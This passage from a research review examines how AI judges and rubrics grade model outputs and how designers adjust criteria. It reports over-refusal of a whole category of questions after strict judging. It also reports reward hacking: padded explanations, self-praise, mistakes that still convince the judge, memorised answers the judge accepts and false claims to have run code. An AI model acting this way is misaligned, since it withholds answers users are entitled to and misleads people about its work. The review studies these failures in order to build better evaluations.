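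The researchers also tried a version in which the judge saw the user's request but not its requirements on format, length and the like, as if those were in a system prompt the judge couldn't see. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points on the same subset, whereas simply asking the model to revise had raised it by about 6. A judge without the system prompt could therefore lead a model to change correct units to wrong ones under criterion (e), which covers whether the units follow the system prompt.

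The results of the other two tests are less clear. On questions, the blind judge's advice did about as much damage as a bare request to revise, and on arithmetic its effect could be due to chance. The bare request was the most harmful option on arithmetic, where it led the model to break 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check a word limit but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so it may change a right answer just because it was asked to revise. Unlike a bare request, a judge can report no errors, which leaves the answer unchanged.

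With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, blind feedback again lowered all three scores, by 9, 7 and 4 points. Informed feedback raised them by 7, 16 and 6 points, so its benefit depended on the judge. The harm from blind feedback came from false alarms, whereas the incentive argument concerns false passes.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Training can go wrong in both directions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". This is the inequality above with d = 0.5, so answering has the higher expected reward only if the grader is more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the model on about 750 others.

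Some graders had the answer key, while others were language models about the same size as the ones in training. These judges saw only the question and the answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. At the default threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones. Models trained on its verdicts learned to answer every question. After this training, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it trained with the answer key.

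The models memorised which wrong answer the judge accepted for each training question, and this hardly carried over to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted the wrong answers of the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. Yue and Vance confirmed this with an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new ones, which is the rate expected by chance.

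Training on correct verdicts also carried over little to new questions. The researchers compared the trained models with untrained ones that wrote 32 answers to each question and abstained where those answers agreed least. Even models trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer. The grader's knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred.

### How eleven rejections removed a category

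A judge has to reject more answers to teach a model to abstain, so Yue and Vance raised the threshold until each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The Qwen judge then accepted only answers it scored above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

Llama correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, such as empires and dissolved countries, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, including those of the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still gave the capitals of nearly all present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly gave 94% of the capitals it had stopped giving, so it had not forgotten them.

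To test whether the 12 verdicts caused this, the researchers copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals when the grader rejected none of the 12, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them. Strictness alone therefore caused some refusals, but the 12 verdicts caused many more. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, rejecting all 12 instead of none raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

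The trained Llama model was more extreme than its judge, refusing 62–95% of the questions about the capitals of former states that the judge would have accepted. A judge that is only somewhat more doubtful about one kind of question can apparently train a model to avoid nearly all questions of that kind.

A developer would have to count refusals by kind of question to find this problem, because accuracy and the abstention rate would not reveal it. Per 100 new questions, models trained by strict judges refused to answer 25.5 whose answers they had known. Models trained with random rejections, which abstained equally often, refused 26.6, but the models trained by strict judges concentrated their refusals on certain kinds of question.

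A panel of judges did not help because when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too. A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the two trained models lost 85% and 95% of the category.

The pattern of false rejections matters more than their source. On one set of questions, 37–39% of correct answers were rejected because their wording did not match the answer key. These rejections were spread across all kinds of questions, and in four of six runs Qwen learned to answer "I don't know" to everything.

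Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge. They rewarded a model for giving the answer that appeared in at least 20 of its 32 original samples, and for abstaining when no answer did. On average this worked about as well as using the answer key, and the models refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals of former states. It worked less well for Qwen on one set of questions, which it often got confidently wrong. A developer therefore still needs some labelled answers to decide how much agreement between samples to require.

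The models were small and answered short questions, and both categories they lost came from the same dataset. An attempt to find a similar effect in a different refusal task was inconclusive, because the judges' rejections there were not concentrated in particular categories. It is therefore uncertain whether rubric training would produce the same kind of loss.

Another of Yue and Vance's findings may be more relevant to a claim such as "I ran it". A grader that rewarded long answers produced longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, because a model can lengthen any answer. It can also add "I ran it" to any answer that contains a script. If such claims behave like length, false ones should spread much more easily than a wrong capital, but Yue and Vance did not test that.

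### Training on rubrics

A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same rubric. The judge would see the full transcript for one copy and only the response for the other. The researchers would count each copy's false claims about its actions. No such experiment appears to have been published, but the closest ones test parts of the question.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they asked three leading models whether the model deserved credit for the criteria it had just begun to receive credit for. With the weak judge, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medicine and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between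 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Most of these were mistakes in reading the response. In about a third of the cases, for example, the judge gave credit for something the response did not state. So the model in training and its judge can drift from the rubric's meaning even when the response contains all the evidence. The three leading models had no outside evidence either, so their verdicts cannot show how often the judge gave false credit on a criterion about the outside world.

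The rubrics gave the model little reason to be accurate, because only 3.6% of their weight was on criteria that required the judge to check whether something was true. Most of the rest rewarded the response for including particular content. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the share of the rubric satisfied rose from 29% to 43% and the responses nearly tripled in length. But the responses' factual correctness, as rated by the three leading models without a rubric, fell from 4.85 to 4.00 out of 7. Longer responses contain more claims that can be wrong, which may explain the decline, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

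Even a judge asked only about correctness can reward more convincing mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on arithmetic problems with judges that had no answer key. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of a small model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy did not change. In one accepted answer, only the last step was wrong: it gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31, an error that a careful judge could have caught from the text alone.

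Another experiment directly rewarded a model for unsupported self-praise. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on rubrics and added a bonus whenever a second judge found that the response praised itself. After training on medical conversations, the model had learned to praise itself, and its HealthBench score had fallen from 42.8 to 36.1. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

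It sometimes learned more slowly. On an instruction-following task, self-praise took hold only after about 480 training steps, while a bonus for certain words took effect after about 116. A model has to produce a behaviour before training can reward it, and the researchers found that behaviours already common in good answers spread sooner. Claiming "I ran it" may be such a behaviour, since models that run their code often say so. But the researchers added the bonus themselves, so the experiment cannot show how often ordinary judges reward such claims.

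*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most precise test of a grader that fails to check one thing. Models had to explain an access-control program's decisions by naming the features of a request that led the program to allow or block it. The researchers had the program, so they could calculate the true reasons exactly. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with different graders.

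| Grader | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact check of the reasons | 0.871 |
| Checks only whether the named features are enough to explain the decision | 0.667 |
| Checks only whether "allow" or "block" is right | 0.714 |

The true score before training was 0.731. The second grader could not detect irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training named eight features, although three decided the outcome. The grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell. This kind of grader did some damage in every repeat run with other set-ups, but the amount varied.

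The third grader failed differently, because almost every attempt gave the right decision and got full marks. In 137 of 150 training steps, all the attempts scored the same, so the model had nothing to learn from. A criterion that a lenient judge always passes could have the same effect. If every attempt includes "I ran it" and passes, the model learns nothing from that criterion. The criterion pushes the model towards the false claim only while some attempts still state that the script was not run and lose marks for it.

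## How evaluation designers rewrite, reassign or remove such criteria

A developer who cannot get a better judge can still change the rubric. Published rubrics and guidance contain five ways to handle a criterion that the judge cannot check from the response alone. Designers write the correct fact into the criterion, give the judge the source or log, have a program check the criterion instead, narrow it to what the text shows, or remove it. These documents show what designers chose, but few compare that choice with an alternative, so they rarely show that it worked.

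### Writing the fact into the criterion

According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria each. Some of these criteria include the medical facts the judge needs. For example, one awards 5 points for listing low calcium, magnesium or potassium among the causes of leg cramps, which a judge can check without knowing any medicine. By contrast, a criterion in *Health-SCORE* (2026) requires the response to follow "the latest clinical guidelines" for the condition but states none of them, so the judge has to rely on its memory.

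A designer who writes a fact into a criterion checks it once for all responses, so any mistake affects how every response is graded. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), clinicians who adapted HealthBench for Japan questioned the evidence for the leg-cramp criterion but kept it with a note. Correct facts can also differ between countries, so the clinicians rewrote a cancer-screening criterion to fit Japanese practice, in which a positive stool test leads to a colonoscopy rather than a second stool test.

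*Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compares the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of the 985 criteria that concern medicine, contradicted 28 and did not mention 67. For the other 9, they noted a lack of consensus or evidence. A judge that applied the 28 contradicted criteria perfectly could mark down a response for following the guidelines. The exact number of contradicted criteria is doubtful, because a language model did most of the sorting and the researchers allow for an error rate of up to 3%, or about 30 criteria. Dixit and Hosseini instead tested whether the wording of the same criteria gave the grader anything to check against.

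Writing the facts into a criterion works less well when a question has many right answers. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) address this in a benchmark of 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, mostly from smart glasses. Language models and human annotators collect the facts a good answer should contain, with sources, and fixed rules turn them into short checks. For example, if seven dishes would be acceptable, one check requires at least two of the seven, and optional checks give extra credit for each dish. Dishes outside the list don't affect the score.

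The judge decides whether a response meets each check, partly meets it, omits the content or contradicts it. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each verdict, the score for checks of equal importance is

score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

A response that meets six of ten checks and omits the other four scores 0.6. If it contradicts those four, it scores (6 − 8) / (6 + 8), or about −0.14. This sensibly discourages confident errors while the rubric's facts are right. Once a fact goes out of date, though, a response that gives the current one loses more points than a response that omits it. Putting a date and a source beside each fact helps the rubric's author find the ones that need review.

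### Supplying the evidence, or handing the check to a program

In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a training method for research agents, the judge receives each cited claim with the text of the retrieved sources and rates how well the sources support it. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one.

*Grader Agent*, a published set of instructions for judging agents' work, gives the judge the transcript and the output files. One sample criterion, that the agent used a particular text-recognition script, passes because the transcript contains the command that ran the script. The judge must open the output files instead of trusting the transcript's description of them, and must fail anything it cannot verify. It should also report criteria that nobody could verify from the files, so that their author can repair them. This works only if the judge notices such criteria, and Aich and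 colleagues' test gives reason to doubt that it will.

A program can take over when a precise rule will settle the criterion. Anthropic's guide illustrates this with an agent that has to fix a login page that accepts an empty password. The evaluation combines several checks:

- Tests try an empty and a missing password, and both must fail.
- A state check looks in the security log for a blocked login.
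- A tool-call check requires the agent to have read the login code, edited a file and run the tests.
- A language model with a rubric judges the quality of the code.

The guide's refund example divides the work in a similar way. Programs check that the agent verified identity, issued the refund, kept the amount to at most 100 and sent a confirmation. The judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had retrieved. The judge needs the retrieved policy as well as the reply to assess whether the agent kept to it.

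Both examples are illustrations, and Anthropic notes that most coding evaluations need only unit tests and a rubric for quality. It also warns against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches the designer did not expect. Tool-call checks are therefore best kept for steps that matter in themselves, such as confirming a customer's identity, and for steps the agent says it took.

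Grading programs can also reject correct work. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. The benchmark had several faults, including rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After a researcher fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the model scored 95%.

Some rubrics specify how each criterion will be checked. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* tags each criterion for either a program, which is given the expected value, or a judge, which is given a written reference. The program should check a value that a model extracts from the response, not the model's judgment. In the rainfall example, a model can extract "812 mm" for a program to compare with the correct mean. If the model passes on "the script ran" instead, the program only repeats the model's guess.

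### PaperBench, with and without execution

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) divides the question of whether code works into parts that need different evidence. Agents must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and write a script that runs all the experiments. The rubrics, which the researchers wrote with an author of each paper, contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria of three types. When an agent stops, the evaluators copy its work to a fresh machine and run the script there. The judge then sees different files for each type.

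| Type of criterion | What it asks | Files the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the code appear to implement the requirement correctly? | Documentation, source code, script |
| Execution | Did a particular computation happen when the script ran? | Documentation, source code, script, log of the fresh run |
| Result match | Does the fresh run reproduce a particular finding? | Documentation, script, log, files from the fresh run |

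The judge also receives the paper, the full rubric and, where necessary, reference notes that the agent never sees. If the submission is too long, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads the top ten. The judge used in the main experiments, o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83 when compared with human grades on five partial replications, while random verdicts had an F1 of 0.49.

The fresh run separates real output from numbers the agent saved during its attempt. It may not catch a program that writes the expected numbers to a file when it runs. The judge does not see the source code when it grades whether results match, so it would have to notice the trick while grading the other two types of criteria. Starace and colleagues recommend testing judges with deliberately deceptive submissions but do not report such a test.

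Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version of PaperBench, called PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the fresh run and grades only the code-development criteria. It needs no expensive graphics processors and lowers the cost of grading from about $66 to $10 per submission. With the same agent design, OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on Code-Dev. Code-Dev leaves out the harder criteria, so the higher score does not mean that the judge made more mistakes. But o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the Code-Dev score is a poor guide to whether the work reproduces a paper's results. Starace and colleagues call it a noisy preliminary indication and say that, in practice, nobody can fully determine whether code is correct without running it.

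*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses part of Code-Dev, the cheaper version of PaperBench, and states that it does not require running the code or verifying results. If a later summary called the benchmark just "PaperBench", readers could easily assume that somebody had run the code.

### Narrowing a criterion to the text

Code-Dev narrows the question from whether code works to whether it looks right. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) narrows its criteria from the start. It gives agents a workbook to analyse but grades only their final message, not the files they create, to separate understanding a workbook from producing one. *PReMISE* (2026) includes a general test of whether a judge can assess a rubric from the response without outside knowledge or fact-checking.

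Narrow criteria can make judges more consistent. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two judges without web access to mark financial research reports. For most criteria, the judges checked whether a piece of analysis was present, such as a comparison with named competitors, not whether it was correct. They agreed on these criteria with a κ of 0.71. They also applied ten general rules about flawed facts, evidence and reasoning, for which the median κ was 0.16. Under one rule, about how reports qualify their sources, one judge flagged 341 questions and the other flagged 25, with only 8 in common. The researchers left these rules out of the score. This made the score more consistent, but a report can now get full marks for an analysis built on wrong numbers.

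In the rainfall rubric, criterion (b) might be narrowed to "gives a source for the published figure", but a model could meet that by citing a made-up yearbook. Aich and colleagues call a rubric "hackable" if a response can easily earn top marks without doing the task well. One of their warning signs is a rubric that gives credit for claims made without evidence, such as that a hotel has "fast Wi-Fi" or "no fees".

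*Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates rubrics automatically, leaves out a criterion or gives it only a minor weight if a response could fully meet it and still be wrong about the central question. Naming a source should earn some credit, because a reader can follow it up, but far less than getting the figure right.

### Removing the criterion

GDPval is a set of professional tasks from many occupations. Its designers mark 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable by their automated grader. *GDPval* (2025) explains that the grader has no internet access, can run only Python, lacks some fonts and has difficulty with sounds other than speech. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports results on 201 of the 220 tasks and lists the 19 it leaves out, so readers can see which jobs the score covers less well. The omitted tasks include work by film editors and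 by audio and video technicians.

Automatic filters remove criteria on a larger scale. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese conversations, discarded 4,512 of its 12,920 generated criteria (34.9%). One filter removes a criterion if the judge's verdict changes over three identical runs. This may catch some cases where the judge is guessing, but if the judge always accepts a response's claim to have run something, its verdict will stay the same and the criterion will pass this filter.

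Another filter removes criteria that every model passes. If every response included a claim that the model had run its script, and the judge accepted all these claims, this filter would remove the criterion as too easy. The final score would then not reflect false claims, and the rubric's author might never learn that the judge could not check them.

### Checking citations outside the rubric

Some designers of research-report benchmarks take citations out of the rubric and check them separately. DeepResearch Bench, as *FS-Researcher* (2026) describes it, has one score for a report's quality and another for its citations. For the citation score, a judge pairs each statement with the web address it cites, removes duplicates, reads the text of each page and decides whether it supports the statement. The benchmark reports the share of pairs that are supported and the average number of supported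 pairs per task. This check covers only cited statements, and it does not test whether the cited page is correct.

Designers then have to decide how the citation result should affect the total. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which covers Chinese legal reports, multiplies the scores:

final score = (coverage + support) × citation trust

A report with 0.8 for coverage and 0.6 for support scores 1.4 if its citations are fully trustworthy, but 0.7 if its trust score is 0.5. A separate citation score is easier to interpret but also easier to omit. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes DeepResearch Bench's citation check but says it does not report the results.

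*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies in advance which criteria depend on outside evidence. For each of these, the judge chooses one claim to check. A second model reads the pages cited in the passage containing that claim and searches for more if necessary. It reports whether the evidence supports the claim, partly supports it, contradicts it or is insufficient. The judge can then revise its score.

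In one case, a report on removing alcohol from wine cited a study for the operating temperatures of one type of machine. The study was about a different process, and the report's score for evidence fell from 4 to 3 out of 5. The citation was real and the temperatures looked plausible, so a judge reading only the report would have had little reason to object.

The whole system agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, with or without these checks. This is weak evidence against checking sources, because the reviewer who supplied the preferences received the question, the definitions and the two reports, and could have missed the same errors as a judge without the checks if they did not open the cited pages.

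The two approaches also differ in how they handle a page that fails to open. Wu and colleagues tell the judge not to treat this as evidence against the claim, which may let an invented address go unpenalised. Their audit found cases where the judge did not follow this instruction. *ICBCBench* (2026), a financial benchmark that checks citations separately from its expert rubric, counts the claim as unsupported, so it penalises a correct report that cites a page behind a paywall.

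People can check some of the criteria that an AI judge cannot check from the response alone, but at greater expense. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), a second expert reviews each grade and confirms that the cited sources exist, support the claims and were allowed by the task.

### Assigning the rainfall criteria

An author can choose among these options by asking four questions about each criterion. The answers below are for the invented rainfall task.

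| Criterion | Does the evidence exist? | Can the judge have it? | What does a check cost? | How harmful is a wrong pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The method is explained clearly | Yes, in the response | Yes, already | One request to the judge | Slightly |
| (b) The published figure is right | Yes, in the weather service's tables | Yes, once the author looks it up | A few minutes per task | Moderately: the user compares the data with a wrong figure |
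| (c) The script runs | Only after somebody runs it | Yes, but a program can use it directly | Some setting up, then seconds per response | Very: the user relies on a broken script |
| (d) The model ran it before reporting | Yes, if the developer kept the log | Yes, with the log | Very little | Very: the user may skip testing the script |
| (e) The units follow the system prompt | Yes, in the system prompt | Yes, by copying it | A slightly longer request | Moderately: the user may misread the result |

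The last two questions belong together. Suppose a judge without the evidence wrongly passes a share q of responses, each wrong pass does harm H, and a reliable check costs k per response. The check is worth its cost when

qH > k

Authors can rarely price H exactly, but the comparison explains why a cheap log search is worthwhile for (d) and why hiring an expert is unnecessary for (a). If a check is too expensive to run on every response, the developer can run it on a random sample.

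The rewritten rubric uses four of the five choices and removes no criteria. The weights, the source of the published figure and the date are also invented.

| Rewritten criterion | Weight | Who checks it, and with what |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Explains which readings the script averages and how it treats missing ones | 1 | Judge, with the response |
| (b) Gives the published average as 809 mm (weather service, 1991–2020; looked up on 1 December 2026) | 2 | Judge, with the response |
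| (c1) The script finishes without an error on the user's file | 2 | Program |
| (c2) The script's result is within 0.5 mm of a mean that the author calculated separately | 3 | Program |
| (d) Any claim to have run the script matches a successful run of the same version | 3 | Judge finds the claim; program searches the log |
| (e) Uses the units that the system prompt requires | 1 | Judge, with the system prompt |

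Criterion (a) is narrower than before because "clearly" depended too much on the judge's taste. Criterion (c) is now two criteria because a script that includes the −999s in its average can finish without an error and still give the wrong mean.

The change to (d) is larger. The criterion originally required the model to have run the script, but now requires only that anything the model says about running it be true. A model that ran nothing now passes if it says so or doesn't mention running the script, so in training it no longer gains by lying about it. The evaluation loses little from this change, because the program runs the script anyway. An author who thinks testing matters in itself can add a separate criterion for it.

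If the developer kept no log, it is better to keep (d) in the rubric and report it as unchecked. The worst option is to narrow it to "says that it ran the script", which would directly reward the false claim. The report for a response that meets every other criterion would then give 9 of 9 checked points, 3 points unchecked because there is no log for (d), and a possible score from 0.75 if the response fails (d) to 1.00 if it passes.

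A second response that uses the wrong units earns 8 of the 9 checked points, so its possible score is 0.67 to 0.92. The ranges overlap, so the second response could be better if its claim is true and the first response's is false. Reporting only the scores on the checked points, 1.00 and 0.89, would hide that possibility.

Even with a log, a weighted average can make a serious failure look minor. A response that lies about running the script but meets every other criterion still scores 0.75. Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by experts and calculated the highest score a response could get while failing one criterion that a panel of simulated experts considered essential. The average was 95% of full marks.

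Asthana and colleagues prevent this by giving a response a total score of zero if the expert scores it zero on any of five broad criteria, one of which covers invented facts and sources. The rainfall rubric could apply the same rule to a false claim under (d). But a wrong "unmet" verdict would reduce the total to zero even when the claim was true, so the rule is safe only when the verdict comes from a reliable log rather than a judge's guess.
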